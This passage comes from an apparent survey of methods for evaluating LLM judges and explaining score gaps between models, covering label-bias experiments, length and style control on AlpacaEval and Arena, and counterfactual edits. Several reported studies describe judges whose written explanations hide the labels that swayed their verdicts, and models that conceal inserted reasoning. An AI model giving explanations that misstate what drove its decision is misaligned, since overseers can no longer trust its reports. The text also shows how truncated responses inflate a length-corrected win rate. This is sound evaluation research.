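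Another of their cases supports reading full responses. They made ten edits to Llama 3 8B with a technique that changes individual facts stored in a model. The edited model's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions about personality hardly changed. In longer responses, it often made unrelated remarks about Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and one of the edited facts was about the capital of Albania. It also turned conversational prompts into questionnaires. A score based only on "yes" or "no" could not have shown either change.

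An accepted statement can still be partly wrong. The method rewards statements that help tell the models apart, so the statements often combine several differences in tone, style and content. If one difference is strong, the whole statement can pass even if another part is wrong. Pope and colleagues say their statements should not be read as explanations of why the models differ.

Other researchers set a harder test by asking whether a description lets someone predict what a model will do. In *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025), one language model described how two simple classifiers differ, and another used the description and the first classifier's outputs to predict the second classifier's outputs. Its accuracy reached 80%, but copying the first classifier's outputs would have been right 75% to 80% of the time for such pairs. In *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language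 through Sample Learning* (Malladi, Menon and colleagues, 2025), a program created inputs on which two classifiers agree or disagree, and people given the resulting explanations predicted the classifiers' behaviour correctly 63.5% of the time.

### Comparing models on existing text

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models by the probabilities they give to words in existing text, rather than by their responses. The text contains about 80 million words, including web pages, books, code and academic papers, and each model gives every word a probability based on the words before it. A sparse autoencoder then groups words that occur in similar contexts and on which the models differ in similar ways. A language model names the groups, and the researchers correct or discard poor names.

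This can reveal differences that an average hides. Perplexity, the usual average, measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B had nearly the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), yet comparing Llama with OLMo models of the same size produced more distinct groups than any other comparison. For instance, the Llama models were better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, while the OLMo models were better at commas and semicolons.

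Tuning Llama 2 7B for chat made its perplexity much worse (13.9, against 9.9 for the original), but the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 groups where the two versions differed. Many of these involved narrative style, common phrases or web formatting.

To check whether such differences also appear in what models write, Tjuatja and Neubig had Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B each generate 500 texts without a prompt. They tested eight predictions about which model would use a certain word or symbol more often. Six were correct, on features such as tabs, commas and web addresses. These results are weak evidence of which model would give a clearer or more accurate explanation, because a model can predict other people's punctuation well and still answer a question badly.

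## Whether the stated reasons produced the score

A developer who reads that a response lost points for a false claim will correct the claim and expect a higher score. The score will rise only if the false claim was what lowered it. Tools such as CLEAR and LLM Comparator, which summarize judges' reasons, also assume that those reasons produced the scores.

Advocates of evaluation with written explanations treat a judge's stated reasons as the basis for its score. Critics reply that a language model can write a convincing justification for almost any score, even one based on something the justification leaves out.

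### Plausible, true and faithful

Suppose a judge's prompt includes a note that a small, outdated model wrote the padded salt answer, and the judge gives the answer 2 out of 5. The judge might write that the answer never explains why ice melts. That sounds plausible to someone who has seen only the score, but it is false because the answer gives the right mechanism. The judge might instead write that the answer wrongly claims salt works however cold it is, which is both plausible and true.

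Even the true statement may not be a faithful explanation of the score, and rereading the answer can't show whether it is. To find out, someone would have to correct the claim about the cold and ask for a new score. If the score stays at 2, but removing the note about the small model raises it to 4, then the note kept the score down.

In experiments on judges, researchers usually add or change something that shouldn't matter, such as a label, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions what they altered.

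### Labels on equivalent summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed pairs of summaries to five open-weight judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should win. Two people compared 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

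The judges saw each pair without labels and with three kinds of label. The "true" labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences, though for the paraphrases this was true only by convention. The "false" labels swapped the two attributions, and the third kind were meaningless, official-looking badges. In a further test, the judges gave a verdict under the false labels, then saw the true ones and judged again.

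The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 under the ordinary method, which asks for a verdict and a brief explanation. The last two columns show how many verdicts changed after the true labels appeared, under the ordinary method and under one that makes the judge record quoted evidence before scoring.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | False labels | Meaningless labels | Changed, ordinary | Changed, evidence first |
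|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% | 85% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% | 78% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 83% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% | 15% |

Adding labels changed the verdicts, but the content of the labels did not fully explain the change. A judge that favours language models should choose summary 1 under the true labels and summary 2 under the false ones. All five judges moved toward summary 1 under both sets of labels. Swapping the labels did not change the totals for Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr. It shifted Gemma and Llama in the expected direction, by 20 and 10 percentage points respectively.

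Tapwal and colleagues nevertheless report almost no influence from the false labels on the ordinary judges. Their main measure compares labelled with unlabelled verdicts and calculates

share = movement toward the favoured summary / all movement,

where "all movement" includes shifts to the other summary and to ties. For the false labels, they define summary 2 as the favoured one, so a large shift toward summary 1 gives a share of zero. But that shift was between 26 and 49 points, which is hardly resistance to labels. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the same counts as strong anchoring toward summary 1. The judges may have reacted to the presence of labels rather than their content, or there may be a mistake in the labelling or analysis. A simple preference for whichever summary came first is less likely, since the researchers say they randomised the order.

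The measure also doesn't show how large an effect is. With true labels, Qwen's ordinary verdicts moved 29 points toward summary 1, for a share of 1.00. Its evidence-first verdicts moved 1 point toward summary 1 and 0.3 points toward summary 2, for a share of 0.77.

The changes after the true labels appeared are just as hard to interpret. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under the false labels, so their changed verdicts must have been for summary 2 or a tie. But both had also chosen summary 1 every time when they saw the true labels from the start, so the true labels alone don't explain the new verdicts. Perhaps these judges change most of their answers whenever someone asks them to reconsider. The study could have tested this by asking again without changing the labels, but it didn't.

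The study gives even less information about the explanations. To check whether an explanation echoed a label, it used a program to compare the explanation's meaning with descriptions of the two labels and record which was closer. An explanation that mentions neither label will still usually be closer to one of them, so this method can't show whether the judges left the labels out of their explanations.

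### Recording evidence before scoring

The evidence-first method looks far more stable, but its judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties, and adding labels barely changed that share. A judge that calls nearly every pair a tie will rarely change its verdict. If a judge called 92% of pairs ties and split the rest at random, as Gemma roughly did, two independent verdicts on the same pair would differ only about 15% of the time, while Gemma changed 22% of its verdicts.

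A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, so the method improved the verdicts. The experiment doesn't show whether the same judges could still resist labels when one summary is better.

Asking judges to reason by criteria without first recording evidence worked less well. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary in each pair or rewrote it in a more confident tone. Ordinary judges moved toward the altered summary by 4 to 11 points, judges who used criteria such as accuracy and fluency by 8 to 14, and judges who recorded evidence first by 2 at most. A confident tone may raise the fluency score and, with it, the total. The differences are small, and the researchers tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals.

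Recording evidence first worked much less well with stronger judges. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) collected 24,000 judgments from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on three datasets. In one condition, the judge wrote down its evidence, then received only those notes in a second request that asked for a verdict. Compared with asking for evidence and verdict together, this lowered agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points and raised the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the answers by 8 to 10 points. Asking for both together did about as well as ordinary judging.

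The two studies measure different things, since a judge's scores can be stable but still wrong. Their methods also differ. Tapwal and colleagues tell the judge to score from its notes, but the prompt printed in their paper still includes the summaries.

Withholding the answers ensures that they can affect the verdict only through the judge's notes. But a label may have influenced what the judge wrote, and the notes may omit something important. Singh concludes that such notes are useful for auditing but shouldn't replace the answers when the judge decides.

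### Labels that explanations leave out

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the explanations themselves. The researchers gave six judges, most of them much larger, 100 pairs of answers from ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories. Labels such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" followed each pair. The researchers swapped the labels, measured the net shift in verdicts and counted how often the explanations mentioned the labels. The table gives some of the most revealing results.

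| Label | Judge | Material | Net shift toward the first label named | Explanations mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| New or old | GPT-4o | ELI5 answers | 30 points | 0% |
| New or old | Qwen3-235B | ELI5 answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | ELI5 answers | −3 points | 46% |

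Whether an explanation mentions a label is not a reliable guide to the label's influence on the verdict. For Claude 3 Haiku, at least 71 of the 100 verdicts must have changed with the labels, yet none of its explanations mentioned them, which is strong evidence that the explanations left out something that decided the verdicts. Qwen's explanations on ELI5 often mentioned an author's ethnicity, but ethnicity had almost no net effect on its verdicts.

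Rarely mentioning a label counts less against a judge's explanations when the label changed its verdicts only slightly. Labels saying whether a person or a language model wrote an answer shifted GPT-4o's ELI5 verdicts by only 6 points, so even a fully faithful judge might have had little reason to mention them. Gender labels had almost no effect on any judge. However, *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found that GPT-4o and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not mention labels that influenced their verdicts.

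### What frontier judges still react to

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested judges available in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They sent every original prompt twice and counted only the changes beyond those that repetition produced. This control was needed because even Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on everyday questions when it received the same prompt again.

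Some familiar biases had nearly disappeared in the newer judges. Swapping the order of two responses changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 21 and 37 for two older judges. Claims that most people preferred a response, or that a famous model wrote it, no longer had an effect above the researchers' threshold for bias.

Emotional tone, invented citations and padding still changed verdicts. On questions with definite answers, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to an average of 77% across all kinds of alteration. Some of the changed verdicts may be justified, since an angry rewrite can be harder to follow and an invented citation is a fault.

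Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant features can still affect the strongest judges' verdicts, but they did not measure whether those judges mention the features in their explanations. The LLM judges wrote a short explanation before every verdict, so the same experiment could test this by counting the mentions, as Marioriyad and colleagues did.

### Reasons before and after a verdict

Reasons can influence a verdict only if they come before it. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the verdict first, and so did Tapwal and colleagues in the prompts they print for ordinary judging and for reasoning by criteria. Their results therefore don't refute advocates who ask for reasons first.

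Some evidence supports those advocates. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges became less consistent when the researchers removed the explanation that normally came before the verdict. Han and Kim's looser comparison of two HealthBench prompts suggested the opposite.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined the probabilities a judge gave to each possible verdict and found that, when the judge reasons first, its written reasoning already commits it to a verdict before it fills one in. This supports the view that the judge decides during or before the written reasoning. But it may have decided in the first sentence and used the rest to justify that verdict.

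Inserted reasoning has a clearer effect. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had an item, such as Einstein, that normally appeared in over 99% of answers. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning the model writes before answering, such as one about avoiding Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. After that, the item appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the inserted reason.

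When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases if that reason was plausible, and in 1% to 18% if it was openly hostile ("I hate human"). When they didn't give the inserted reason, they offered unrelated explanations, such as wanting a more diverse list.

The experiment shows that earlier reasoning can shape a model's answer even when the model's later explanation conceals that influence. But these models weren't acting as judges, and changing an answer by inserting reasoning doesn't prove that a model's own reasoning normally decides its answer. Evaluators who want reasons to affect a score should ask for them before the score, and treat explanations requested afterwards as much weaker evidence of what caused it.

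### Deleting the cited evidence

To check whether the sentences a judge cites determined its score, a researcher can delete them and have the text scored again. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Scoring to Explanations* with 1,230 transcript segments from primary-school mathematics lessons. Nine open language models rated the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7 and, in a separate request, listed the ten most influential sentences. The researchers deleted these one at a time and got a new rating after each deletion.

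They compared these lists with ones from SHAP, a method that estimates each sentence's contribution by testing many combinations of sentences. They applied SHAP to eight smaller models trained for the task and concluded that it is substantially more faithful than the language models' own choices.

Their headline averages don't support such a large difference. Deleting a sentence that SHAP had chosen lowered the smaller models' ratings by 0.018 points on average, and deleting one that a language model had chosen itself lowered that model's rating by 0.017. The largest drop came from deleting sentences that Qwen3-235B had chosen itself, which lowered its rating by 0.039 points per sentence, or about 0.4 points after ten deletions. Deleting random sentences had almost no effect on its rating.

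Exchanging the lists gives better evidence. Sentences chosen by language models had less effect on the smaller models than SHAP's choices did, while SHAP's top choice often shifted the language models' ratings too. On average, the two kinds of list shared only one or two sentences.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in the averages, because deleting poor feedback should raise a rating and deleting good feedback should lower it. Deletions can also make a conversation hard to follow. These models listed sentences rather than writing explanations, so the study tests only part of what a critique contains.

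*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead reversed the whole response, keeping the HealthBench conversation and one criterion fixed, so that the verdict on that criterion should change. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. If the reversals worked as intended, the content of the response can't have decided most of these verdicts, even if the judge described it well.

A stated reason can be faithful even if fixing the fault it names leaves the score unchanged. If a patch fails two of FrontierCode's blocking criteria, fixing one fault leaves its score at 0. Either fault is enough to produce that score, so fixing only one at a time would make both look irrelevant. A fair test has to fix them together as well as separately.

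### A true reason that doesn't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this problem in decisions that follow written rules, where a program can calculate exactly which facts matter. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A language model explains that the family's assets are too high. This is a correct reason, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be refused because it owns the home.

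Three language models then judged 2,800 explanations of refusals that could have several independent causes. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Many of these ratings were probably deserved, since most explanations named a rule that applied. But the ratings barely differed between explanations that could help someone reverse the refusal and those that couldn't.

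Arunkumar measured this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. The correctness ratings scored 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They did about as poorly at separating explanations that named a rule that actually applied from those that didn't (0.54 to 0.56).

It worked much better to ask a more specific question, whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would reverse the refusal. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on this question and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. A second judge can therefore help check explanations, but general approval of the reasons is weak evidence that they are complete or even true. The study doesn't test whether a judge's reasons produced its own scores, because these decisions came from the rules.

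Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that written reasons fitted wrong verdicts as well as correct ones, so a reason that fits its verdict is little reassurance. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter test that compares each of a judge's main reasons with those people gave. This can show that a correct verdict came with poor reasons, but a judge could still list the same reasons as people and base its verdict on something else.

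### Reasons that a reader can check

Defenders of written reasons can reply that many uses of those reasons don't depend on what produced the score. If a judge writes that road salt absorbs heat as it dissolves, a reader can look this up and compare it with the padded answer. The answer's false claim needs correcting whether or not it lowered the score.

A judge's stated reason is sometimes more accurate than its score. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on real students' mathematics, a judge sometimes named the key error in a solution but still gave the solution too many points. The reason evidently didn't determine the score, but a teacher could use it to find the mistake and lower the mark.

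Reasons can also show that a judge is applying the wrong standard. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the interpretations, and people also rated 60 of them. Claude gave 59 of those 60 full marks for coherence, so its coherence scores could hardly distinguish good interpretations from bad ones.

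The judge's comments were more informative. After an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness to the source, commenting that it added information "not explicitly stated". Han and colleagues found similar objections in other large disagreements and concluded that the judge took remarks too literally. They could use the comments to look for a specific problem, but they didn't test whether this literal standard caused the low scores.

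Checkable reasons therefore help people find errors in a response, give feedback to its writer and decide which scores a person should review. Readers still have to look for faults the judge missed, and they can't find a hidden influence on the score by checking the stated reasons. A developer who wants to know which change will raise the score has to make the change and score the response again. An evaluator who wants to show that labels don't affect a judge has to change the labels and do the same.

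## Whether a described difference accounts for a score gap

Suppose readers prefer model A's responses to model B's in 64% of comparisons, and an evaluator notices that A gives many more worked examples. To conclude that A wins because of its examples, the evaluator needs separate evidence for each of three claims.

| Claim | In this case | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A gives worked examples more often than B | Counts from held-out responses |
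| Association | Responses with worked examples win more often | Verdicts on many responses, with and without examples |
| Cause | The examples produce part of A's lead | Verdicts on the same responses before and after someone removes the examples |

VibeCheck and Kempf and colleagues' method provide descriptions, and VibeCheck also measures associations, but neither tests causes.

An accurate description of how two models differ may have nothing to do with the verdicts. One model might use more semicolons, for example, which few readers notice. Even a difference that is associated with winning may not be the cause. A model that understands a question well can both give examples and avoid mistakes, and responses with examples will then win more often even if readers care only about the mistakes.

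A trait can account for a score gap only if it also differs between the models. Even if readers care a lot about spelling, it can't explain A's lead when neither model makes spelling mistakes.

### Adding traits to a preference model

Evaluators who already have thousands of votes can look for associations without collecting anything new. They add terms for traits such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

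P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + … + gₖzₖ)).

Here s_A and s_B are the models' strengths on a logarithmic scale. The trait terms work as in VibeCheck's preference formula. Each z is the difference between the two responses on a trait, and each g is that trait's weight. Setting every z to zero gives an estimate of how often A would win if the responses matched on those traits.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this idea to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge, and as a judge it favoured long responses. Their formula for a model's chance of beating the baseline is

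P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + φ tanh(d/σ) + ψγ)),

where θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline and ψγ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two responses and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. Dropping the length term gives the length-controlled win rate.

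Claude 3 Opus, whose responses were about a third shorter than the baseline's, won 29.0% of comparisons before the correction for length and 40.4% after it. By this estimate, length accounted for 11.4 of the 21 points between its original score and an even 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows win rates for four of the six models.

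| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Concise, controlled | Standard, controlled | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |

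The correction removed nearly all of the variation for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the range shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, although it shrank substantially relative to the model's score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that another model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% as the length instructions changed. Either the correction did not remove all of the judge's preference for length, or the more detailed responses were better.

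Length control also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Arena's voters tend to prefer longer responses too, so a closer match with their votes doesn't show that the correction fully removed the preference for length.

### Style control on Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to the human votes on Chatbot Arena, which this research group then ran. It included the length of each response and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the trait is

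z = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B),

where L is the number of tokens. A program then rescales each trait so that the weights are comparable. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra tokens count for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520.

| Traits included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
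| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest weight. If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. With all four traits included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok 2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

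The site, now called Arena, still uses this approach. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley-Terry ranking with extra terms for style, and the company publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, found that the style weights were fairly stable between April and July 2025.

However, the weights don't apply to every use. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ordinary ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

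In May 2026 Arena added two terms unrelated to style, after it began turning some one-model chats into comparisons. Votes in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Scale AI's competing leaderboard corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

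### When thorough answers are also longer

These corrections can go wrong because thorough answers are often both longer and more accurate. Suppose A and B answer 100 prompts, and voters care only about accuracy. On 60 prompts, A's response is more thorough, which makes it longer and more accurate than B's, and A wins 48 (80%). On the other 40, the two responses have the same length and accuracy, and A wins 20 (50%). A wins 68 of the 100 comparisons.

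In a preference model that includes length but not accuracy, A's estimated win rate would be 50% when the responses are equally long, so length would appear to explain all 18 points of A's lead above 50%. Yet padding B's responses to the length of A's wouldn't win B any more votes. This is confounding, in which a variable left out of the model (here, thoroughness) affects both the trait (length) and the outcome (votes).

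In LMSYS's formula, a trait's weight depends on which other traits are included. Lists had a weight of 0.111 without length in the formula and 0.031 with it, so most of their apparent effect came from the longer responses they tend to appear in. If someone could measure accuracy and add it, the weight for length might also fall. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

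The prompt can be a confounder too. In a 2025 analysis of tone, Arena found that very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". Those prompts lead to both the rude response and the vote for it, so a model that was rude to everyone would presumably lose votes.

Dubois and colleagues showed that someone could exploit confounding to inflate a win rate. They cut most of GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened responses were useless, but the regression attributed their losses to length. Controlling for length therefore raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large length weights reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

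If A's responses are longer than the baseline's by about the same amount on every prompt, the length term is nearly constant. The votes then can't show how much of A's score comes from length and how much from A's overall strength. Arena can partly avoid this problem by estimating one length weight from comparisons among many models, but it then has to assume that length affects votes equally for all of them.

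### Removing the trait and scoring again

In an experiment, the evaluator doesn't have to measure every confounder. The evaluator removes the trait from A's responses, changes as little else as possible, and has judges who don't know about the edit compare the edited responses with B's.

In the opening example, A wins 64% of comparisons. Suppose it wins 56% once a language model has removed its worked examples. The examples then seem to account for 8 of the 14 points by which A was above even, or 57% of its lead. (The score gap between A and B is twice as large, at 64 − 36 = 28 points, but the share is the same.)

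The language model may also have made the prose duller or dropped a useful detail when it removed the examples. To check, the evaluator has the model rewrite A's original responses while keeping the examples.

| Version of A's responses | A's win rate | Points above even |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 14 |
| Rewritten, examples kept | 62% | 12 |
| Rewritten, examples removed | 56% | 6 |

Rewriting alone lowers A's win rate by 2 points, so the fair comparison is between the two rewritten versions. Those differ by 6 points, which means the examples account for half of the remaining 12 points.

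Even that share may be imprecise. Suppose there are 400 prompts and removing the examples turns 40 wins into losses and 16 losses into wins. The net change is 24 verdicts, or 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 9.6 points. If the 12-point lead were exact, the examples could account for 20% to 80% of it.

Removing the examples also shortens the responses, so part of the drop might come from length. The evaluator could replace each example with an equally long restatement of the general rule, but readers may find the repetition annoying. Since every edit has side effects, a result is more convincing if several different edits produce it.

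Another check is to add worked examples to B's responses. If B's score doesn't rise, A's advantage may come from choosing good examples rather than just including them.

### Why the shares need not add up

If an evaluator repeats the experiment for several traits, the shares may not total 100%. Suppose A's responses have both worked examples and clear headings, B's have neither, and without them A's win rate would be only 50%. The table shows A's win rate for three ways the traits could combine.

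| How the traits combine | With both | With only one | With neither | Drop from removing either one | Sum of the two drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 62% | 60% | 50% | 2 points | 4 of 12 points |
| Both are necessary | 62% | 50% | 50% | 12 points | 24 of 12 points |
| Each triples the odds of winning | 90% | 75% | 50% | 15 points | 30 of 40 points |

In the first case, each trait seems to account for only a sixth of the lead, although together they account for all of it. In the second, each seems to account for the whole lead. The third case follows the preference formula exactly, but the drops still don't add up, because the formula adds effects on a logarithmic scale rather than in percentage points.

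A trait's share can also be negative. If readers dislike A's emoji, removing them will increase A's lead, so the other traits must account for more than 100% of the original lead.

Arena's rankings show a similar pattern. Controlling for length alone moved Grok 2 mini down nine places, as did controlling for formatting alone, but controlling for both moved it down only twelve. Rank is a rough measure, though, because it depends on how close the neighbouring models' scores are.

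Removing the traits in every possible order and averaging each trait's effect makes the shares add up. But this gives each trait 6 points in both of the first two cases, so the average doesn't show whether a developer could safely drop one of them. The method also requires a version of each response for every combination of traits, or 1,024 versions for ten traits.

### Changing responses to test a reward model

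Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, edit responses to study why a reward model, which predicts readers' preferences, ranks one above another. They chose 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them. It makes the preferred response worse on that attribute and, separately, the rejected response better. If the preference flips, Jiang and colleagues treat the attribute as strongly relevant to the original choice.

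One example of the method involves a student who wants to pass a chemistry exam. The preferred response suggests revising types of chemical bond and practising with a friend, while the rejected one vaguely suggests reading a book. Making the preferred response vaguer lowers its reward without flipping the preference, but changing it to suggest copying from the friend flips the preference.

For comparison, GPT-4o also randomly rewrote each response 15 times without a named attribute. The table shows how often at least one of the 15 rewrites flipped the preference. HelpSteer2 is a dataset of longer responses.

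| Dataset | Preferred response, named attributes | Preferred response, random rewrites | Rejected response, named attributes | Rejected response, random rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 76% | 64% | 85% | 38% |
| Helpfulness | 81% | 84% | 98% | 23% |
| HelpSteer2 | 83% | 86% | 39% | 5% |

Random rewrites of the preferred response caused a flip about as often as targeted ones, so the named attribute may not have caused the flip. Almost any rewrite may make a good response worse. The random rewrites could change meaning as well as wording, so they are not a neutral control. The results for rejected responses are more convincing because random rewrites seldom improved those enough to win.

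Whether a preference flips also depends on how close the two responses were initially, so a serious fault may not reverse a clear win even though a trivial one can reverse a near tie. The change in reward measures an attribute's effect better, and Jiang and colleagues report it for individual examples.

One of those examples compares two reward models with the same design but different training data. Both preferred a refusal to give private details about the owner of a phone number. The older model's preference flipped when edits made the response less assertive or less appropriate in tone. The newer model, whose training data included examples about harmlessness, flipped only when edits changed the response's sensitivity or informativeness. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the newer model had the more trustworthy basis for its choice. This is a single case that they picked as representative,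 but it shows how editing can reveal a difference between two models that prefer the same response.

### Explaining behaviour by editing prompts

Designing such edits by hand is slow. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an AI agent design the edits, though to prompts rather than responses. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in them. An agent then changes the prompt in various ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

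In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not. Gemma's answers were evidently based on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

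A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Cheaper investigating models also succeeded at less than a tenth of that cost.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, could help predict the results without running the experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It did this with and without each of three tools:

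- Activation oracles answer questions about the internal activity.
- Natural-language autoencoders describe it in prose.
- Sparse autoencoders list the features that are active.

None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models studied, and replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change that. The tools often identified the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the prose descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

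Training a model on the results of these experiments did improve its predictions of its own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same results predicted that behaviour just as well, so the first model seemed to have no special insight into itself.

Even CHIVE's written explanations may be partly wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured outcomes instead. They also removed experiments that changed several things at once or didn't give the same result when repeated. Each check excluded about 10% of the claims. The remaining cases have a clear cause that a prompt edit can isolate, so they may be easier to explain than most differences in quality.

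### From one behaviour to a score gap

CHIVE explains why one model does something odd on one prompt. Explaining why one model beats another would require measuring a different outcome, the win rate over a representative set of prompts. The final test should also use held-out prompts, because the largest trait effect on the first set may be partly due to luck.

Changing the prompt for both models would alter B's responses too, so the evaluator would have to edit A's finished responses or give A alone an instruction such as "do not use worked examples". Editing the finished responses measures what the examples contributed to them, which is more useful for someone who wants to know why A won. With the instruction, A may make up for the missing examples by explaining the rule more clearly, so its win rate could fall less. That result is more useful to a developer who is deciding how A should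 write.

Either way, the experiment needs a control, such as the rewrite that keeps the examples. With 400 prompts, the original responses and two rewritten versions require 1,200 comparisons with B. At ten minutes each, people would need 200 hours to test a single trait. An LLM judge could make the same comparisons with far less human time, but the result would explain that judge's preference for A, which might not depend on the same traits as people's.
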